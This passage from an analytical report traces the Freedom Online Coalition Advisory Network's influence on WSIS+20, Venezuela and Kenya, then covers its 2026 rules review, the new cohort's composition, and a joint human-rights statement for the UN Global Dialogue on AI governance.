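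The network's advice on WSIS+20 can be compared more closely with the results. WSIS+20 was the UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in 2003 and 2005 and established the Internet Governance Forum. The forum's mandate was due to expire in 2025. The network's recommendations are public in *FOC Advisory Network Proactive Advice*, which Avri Doria (2025) forwarded to ICANN colleagues on 13 February.

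| The network's request | Governments' position before the advice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A long-term or permanent mandate for the forum | Members wanted to defend the forum's mandate (May 2024) | The UN gave the forum permanent status (December 2025) |
| A meaningful voice for non-government groups | Joint statement in support (December 2024) | Members agreed to stress the multistakeholder model (June 2025) |
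| Outside experts on national delegations | None found in the committee's minutes | Estonia, Switzerland and Canada had opened their delegations to a UN commission meeting (by March 2025) |
| An executive coordinator and some UN regular-budget money for the forum | None found in the committee's minutes | None found in the committee's minutes |

WACC's *A strategic window for digital justice* reports the forum's permanent mandate. This is the most impressive match with the network's advice but the least useful as evidence of influence, because the forum might well have become permanent without that advice. Coalition members had spoken of defending the forum nine months before the advice. Other groups also wanted a permanent forum. A message on an ICANN list, *IG/WSIS+20 informal group meeting* (2025), describes "various communities" working together to ask for one. The decision was also up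 to the UN's whole membership, of which the coalition is a small part.

The December 2024 statement came before the advice, but network members had helped to draft it. The network may therefore have influenced the governments' earlier position, and a comparison that starts in February 2025 would miss any such influence.

The delegations are better evidence, because the request was specific and three governments had acted within about six weeks. In March Estonia also told the committee that the network was worried about outside participation in the review, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #3 2025* (2025). But neither Estonia nor the other two governments said they had acted because of the advice, and they may have decided to act before receiving it.

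The most direct evidence of the network's influence is in the coalition's own minutes. The Netherlands had written a paper of proposals to help coalition members in the negotiations, and the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #7 2025* (2025) records that the updated draft "reflects recent inputs, including contributions from recent FOC-AN Proactive Advice". The minutes do not specify which advice was used or which passages it changed, but the February text is the most likely source.

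Members had also agreed in June that each government could use the paper to inform its own position, and the coalition did not adopt it as a common one. The advice reached the governments' working papers, but nobody has shown that it changed what a government argued for in New York. The request for an executive coordinator would have been a good test of the advice's influence, since fewer people were likely to have thought of it independently, but it does not appear in the committee's minutes from March to July 2025.

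### Venezuela, Kenya and the publication of advice

The network could prompt the governments to start work on a country. In August 2024 it sent them advice on digital repression in Venezuela and held a briefing. By early October the Netherlands and Canada had circulated a draft statement. The coalition's minutes, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #9 2024* (2024), present the draft as a follow-up to the advice. But the Netherlands would proceed only if EU members were united, and in June 2025 the Support Unit cited the Venezuela text as an example of a statement the coalition had paused.

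Kenya's case was more awkward because it is a founding member of the coalition. Governments discussed reports of an internet shutdown there in mid-2024. The Dutch embassy called it a single incident and said Kenya's president was using the online space positively. The Support Unit found that the coalition had no clear steps to take before moving to expel a member.

By November, Kenya had reportedly ordered operators to suspend Telegram, and there were also reports of further shutdowns and the abduction of protesters. The network was preparing advice, according to the minutes of the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #11 2024* (2024). The Netherlands had contacted Kenya's representative and sent material from network members to the Dutch embassy in Nairobi. The Dutch argued that direct diplomacy worked better than public messages. Britain agreed but said the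 governments could review the approach later. Estonia wanted the network to know that "silent diplomacy" was under way.

This may have been the right choice, since a public rebuke can end a useful conversation. It also meant that Kenyan campaigners, who in 2017 had used the country's membership to press for an open internet, could not see whether the coalition was doing anything for them.

At the same November meeting, the Support Unit reported that the network wanted its advice to be published routinely. The Steering Committee would be able to object if it considered a text confidential. The network's terms had made publication the default since 2018, and some earlier advice was already public, so the change was mainly to practice. The WSIS+20 advice appeared on the coalition's website within three months.

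The Kenya advice does not appear to be public. The minutes do not show whether the network finished it or whether a government objected to its release. Kenya comes up only once in the committee's minutes from March to July 2025, when Estonia reported a successful lunch in Brussels on digital public infrastructure with Kenya and four other African countries.

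## New rules, new members and a shared AI statement, 2026

In December 2025 the United States applied for a seat on the coalition's Steering Committee for the coming year. It was one of seven governments that had applied by 10 December, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes FOC Steering Committee 11 4 December 2025* (2026). On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international organisations, including the coalition. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said these bodies had become "dominated by progressive ideology", according to TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned*. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* pointed out that three of the 66 dealt with cybersecurity, which the administration still called a priority.

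The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal on 10 February, in a letter to Switzerland, the Chair for 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) said it regretted the decision and would welcome the country back. The withdrawal left 41 members. Konstantinos Komaitis of DFRLab, who sits on the Advisory Network, had already objected in January. In *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, Komaitis (2026) wrote that the decision had "outsized strategic implications", though it was easy to miss among the US exits from climate and development bodies.

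The loss of a founding member could have reduced the grants that pay for the Support Unit, and therefore the help available to the network. The Steering Committee's minutes for January and February do not record a cut. The unit already had a budget for 2026, and in February it was planning practical training for officials at three meetings that year. It would add online classes if money and interest allowed, a fairly normal condition that does not point to a shortfall.

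The network lost no seats, because its members do not represent governments, and American organisations could still apply. But it could no longer reach the US government through the coalition, as it had during the UN cybercrime treaty talks.

### The rules review

The governments had accepted the disputed 2024 selection on condition that they and the network review the rules before the next one. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #1 2026* (2026) describes a Review Committee made up of the Support Unit, the network's co-chairs and the governments of Switzerland, Estonia and the Netherlands. The review started late, with the committee first meeting on 12 February 2026, about four months before the serving cohort's mandate ran out.

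The resulting terms of reference limit members to two consecutive two-year terms, and members must reapply in the open competition for a second. The 2018 terms of reference had simply made membership renewable. Every serving member had to reapply for the 2026 selection. But the limit forced nobody out that year, because the 2024 to 2026 term counts as a member's first, even for someone who joined in 2018. Members who returned in 2026 must step down in 2028.

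The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Advisory Network (FOC-AN) Selection Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) sets out how to divide the seats:

- No stakeholder group should hold more than about 40 per cent of them.
- Africa and Asia-Pacific should each have at least four seats, Latin America and the Caribbean three, Eastern Europe two, and Western Europe and Others four.
- No region should hold more than 40 per cent.
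- Women and gender-diverse people should hold at least 40 per cent.

The regional minimums add up to 17 of the 30 seats, leaving 13 open to applicants from any region. Western Europe and Others, the only category that fits North America, could take up to eight of the open seats on top of its guaranteed four, for a total of 12, or 40 per cent. Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America are together guaranteed 11 seats, or 37 per cent, far below the global South's share of applications in 2024.

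These figures are guides rather than strict quotas. The Support Unit may depart from them if the applicant pool makes them hard to meet and it clearly justifies doing so. It may also use its discretion to protect the network's quality.

The unit normally assigns candidates who represent an organisation to the region of its headquarters, and those who apply as individuals to the region of their nationality. A Kenyan representing a Washington organisation would count towards Western Europe and Others, but towards Africa if they applied as an individual. The rule stops large northern organisations from taking southern seats by nominating southern staff. It also gives those staff a reason to apply as individuals, and the unit can only partly guard against that by considering the capacity in which they apply.

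### Who chooses the advisers

The Support Unit, rather than a committee of serving network members, now reviews the applications and proposes the complete list. It judges candidates on their CVs and motivation letters and gives some credit for earlier involvement with the coalition, which helps insiders.

The unit may consult serving members and must show the proposed list to those who are not applying. Every member who wanted to stay in 2026 had to apply, so only departing members could comment on the list.

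There is a good case for the change, because advisers who choose their successors may favour colleagues and familiar organisations, while the unit's staff have no seats to protect. But the staff depend on grants from the governments the network advises, and DFRLab had already reported a complaint about the influence of their employer, Global Partners Digital. The coalition plans to review the unit's role after this selection, so the arrangement may not last.

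The two rulebooks also differ on the governments' role in the process. Under the terms of reference, "the FOC Steering Committee shall be notified" of the outcome. The selection procedure instead requires the unit to submit the list to the committee for "confirmation in accordance with the ToR", although the terms of reference contain no confirmation step.

A committee that has to confirm the list, rather than just be notified of it, can delay it or send it back, which could keep out critics and weaken the network's independence. Governments delayed the list in 2024. The terms ought to prevail because the procedure exists to put them into practice, but the unit would still find it hard to seat somebody whom the governments had refused to confirm. The coalition could settle the matter by limiting confirmation to a check that the unit had followed the rules.

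### The 2026 to 2028 cohort

The open call closed on 10 May, and the Freedom Online Coalition (2026) promised applicants an answer in June. Media Rights Agenda has listed 29 of the 30 people selected. Its executive director, Edetaen Ojo, kept his seat.

At least nine of them were in the outgoing cohort. Besides Ojo and Komaitis, they are Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, Alexandria Walden of Google, Juan Carlos Lara of Derechos Digitales, Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of Tech Global Institute, Zach Lampell of ICNL and Michael Samway, who teaches at Georgetown University. This was by far the largest turnover in the network's history. Between 23 and 25 members had stayed on in each of the previous three selections.

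The members no longer include Access Now, Article 19, Freedom House, the Association for Progressive Communications, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Amazon or Salesforce. Matthew Shears, who helped set up the network, and Tatiana Tropina, one of the coalition's more candid critics, are also gone. Some may have chosen not to reapply, so their absence does not show that the Support Unit rejected them.

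The newcomers include representatives of Meta, Cloudflare, the human rights video organisation Witness, Data Privacy Brasil and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Microsoft and Paradigm Initiative kept their places but sent different people.

Sixteen of the 29 appear to work for rights groups, research bodies or other non-profit organisations. Five come from business: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Cloudflare and the International Chamber of Commerce. Three have university posts, and one works for DotAsia, which runs the .asia internet domain. The other four are individual experts, including a former official of Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

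If all 16 in the first group count as civil society, they hold 53 per cent of the seats, over the guideline of about 40 per cent. To bring the number down to 12, the Support Unit would have to place four of them in another group. This is possible because applicants identify their own stakeholder group, and a research body such as DFRLab could choose academia.

The regional balance is also uncertain. The coalition's own classification does not appear to be public, so the following count is based mainly on where each member's organisation has its headquarters.

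| Region | Guideline for 30 seats | Members placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | At least 4 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | At least 4 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | At least 2 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | At least 3 | 3 |
| Western Europe and Others | 4 to 12 | 14 |
| Unclear | None | 5, plus the unnamed member |

Africa meets its minimum exactly. Asia-Pacific and Eastern Europe may well meet theirs once the unit has assigned the unclear cases and the people who applied as individuals to regions. Western Europe and Others is probably over its ceiling of 12. Eleven of its 14 members work for companies or non-profit organisations that are clearly headquartered there, and Samway and the former Ofcom official probably belong there too. If the region is over its ceiling, the unit was required to explain this to the Steering Committee.

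The cohort exceeds the target of 12 women and gender-diverse people. Media Rights Agenda uses the title "Ms" for 16 of the cohort's 29 members.

### A statement with two sets of signatories

On 25 February, fifteen days after the American letter, Switzerland suggested that the coalition and its advisers write a joint statement for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all UN member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (2026) records that members broadly welcomed the idea. They thought a multistakeholder text would carry more weight, and some wanted it to focus on freedom of expression. They also raised the practical problems of how to organise the drafting and how to respect the neutrality expected of the Dialogue's co-chairs.

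The United States, which had most clearly resisted joint drafting in 2024, had since withdrawn. The minutes record no link between its withdrawal and the Swiss proposal, and the remaining governments might have overruled an American objection anyway.

The coalition released the text to coincide with the Dialogue. The signatories insist that AI governance rest on international human rights law and include the people AI affects most. They say states should not use AI for unlawful or arbitrary surveillance, for censorship, or to target journalists and activists, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). States should also strengthen protection against AI-made disinformation and intimate images, and ensure that training data represent the groups most at risk of discrimination.

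Much of this repeats the coalition's 2025 statement, and so do the calls for human rights impact assessments, meaningful human oversight and a remedy for people who are harmed. In the new text, the signatories give more attention to unequal power between countries. They want investment in skills and scientific cooperation, including between developing countries, and support for national and regional plans such as the African Union's AI strategy.

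CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* (2026) reports that they also want the UN Dialogue to connect existing work, including the Internet Governance Forum and the Global Digital Compact, instead of creating parallel structures. This would suit the coalition and its advisers, who have spent years building influence in those forums.

Members of the new cohort and former members from the outgoing one endorsed the statement. Media Rights Agenda does not name them or say how many there were. It attributes the text to the coalition's members but does not list the governments that supported it, so their number cannot be compared with the 24 members that back the 2025 statement.

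When the network advises on a statement, the governments decide what to do with its comments and the statement remains theirs, so an adviser can criticise it afterwards. An adviser who endorses a statement takes public responsibility for all of it, including any compromises that governments demanded, and may find it awkward to criticise the same wording later. In return, advisers gain some leverage, because governments that want their endorsement have to produce a text the advisers are willing to sign. If the advisers refuse, the governments can still publish alone.

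The network's 2026 terms contain no procedure for this and no rule on whether members may endorse a coalition statement individually. The timing also limits what the signatures can show about influence. Applicants were due to hear the result in June, so the new members would have had little time to shape a text published in early July. If the network changed the wording, the outgoing members were probably responsible for most of the changes.

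### After the Dialogue

The effect of the coalition's statement on the Dialogue is difficult to find. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, five civil society coalitions called the meeting an important start. But on three points they found the opposite of what the statement had asked for: speakers had dealt with human rights unevenly across the themes, women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part, and governments and outsiders had few chances to talk directly.

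The five groups were also still asking the Dialogue's co-chairs to acknowledge in their summary that human rights law already applies to AI. They called for bans or moratoriums on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, which goes further than the summaries of the coalition's text do. Their thematic recommendations do not mention the coalition's statement.

Even if the co-chairs adopted language close to the coalition's, it would be hard to credit the coalition. Impact assessments, human oversight and access to a remedy appear in both documents, and some of the same organisations work through both channels. Hickok, for example, is a network member and the managing director of the Global Network Initiative.

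One small trace appears elsewhere. The Global Network Initiative's *FINAL REPORT MAP AI Event* says that Remy Friedman, an adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, cited the coalition's commitment to representing the global South when he described preparations for Switzerland's 2027 AI summit. But Switzerland chairs the coalition, so he was citing a commitment that his own government had promoted.

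### Plans for the fifteenth anniversary

The coalition turns 15 in December 2026, and Switzerland has used the occasion to ask how governments can involve outsiders in practice. The first regional discussion took place in Abidjan on 15 April, and the network's co-chair, 'Gbenga Sesan, moderated it. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC 15th Anniversary* (2026) reports that participants thought consultation works best when law and routine practice require it. They considered Ghana's joint cybersecurity committee a model worth studying. In Kenya, by contrast, civil society groups had gone to court to make the government talk to them. Participants also complained that large NGOs crowd out the grassroots groups closest to the people affected.

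The coalition planned a second African discussion for 7 May in Lusaka, alongside RightsCon, a major digital-rights conference. RightsCon was cancelled, which the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Chair Statement on RightsCon Cancellation* (2026) called a serious blow to groups already short of money and political space. The network also wrote an advisory note. Its members saw the cancellation as part of a wider pattern of political pressure on open forums, according to Media Rights Agenda's *FOC Network Says RightsCon Cancellation Raises Alarm Over Geopolitical Pressure* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* welcomed the coalition's criticism but argued that strong statements could not replace material support. A European discussion was scheduled for 27 May.

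The coalition intends to launch the results at its last strategy meeting of the year, in December. In February, Switzerland had proposed a multistakeholder anniversary statement and a practical mechanism that might include funding. The published plan, the Freedom Online Coalition's *15th Year Anniversary* (2026), includes a "high-level FOC joint statement" and a set of practical resources. Network members can contribute to both through the consultations. They endorsed a statement in July, but the plan does not offer them the chance to endorse this one, and it does not mention funding.
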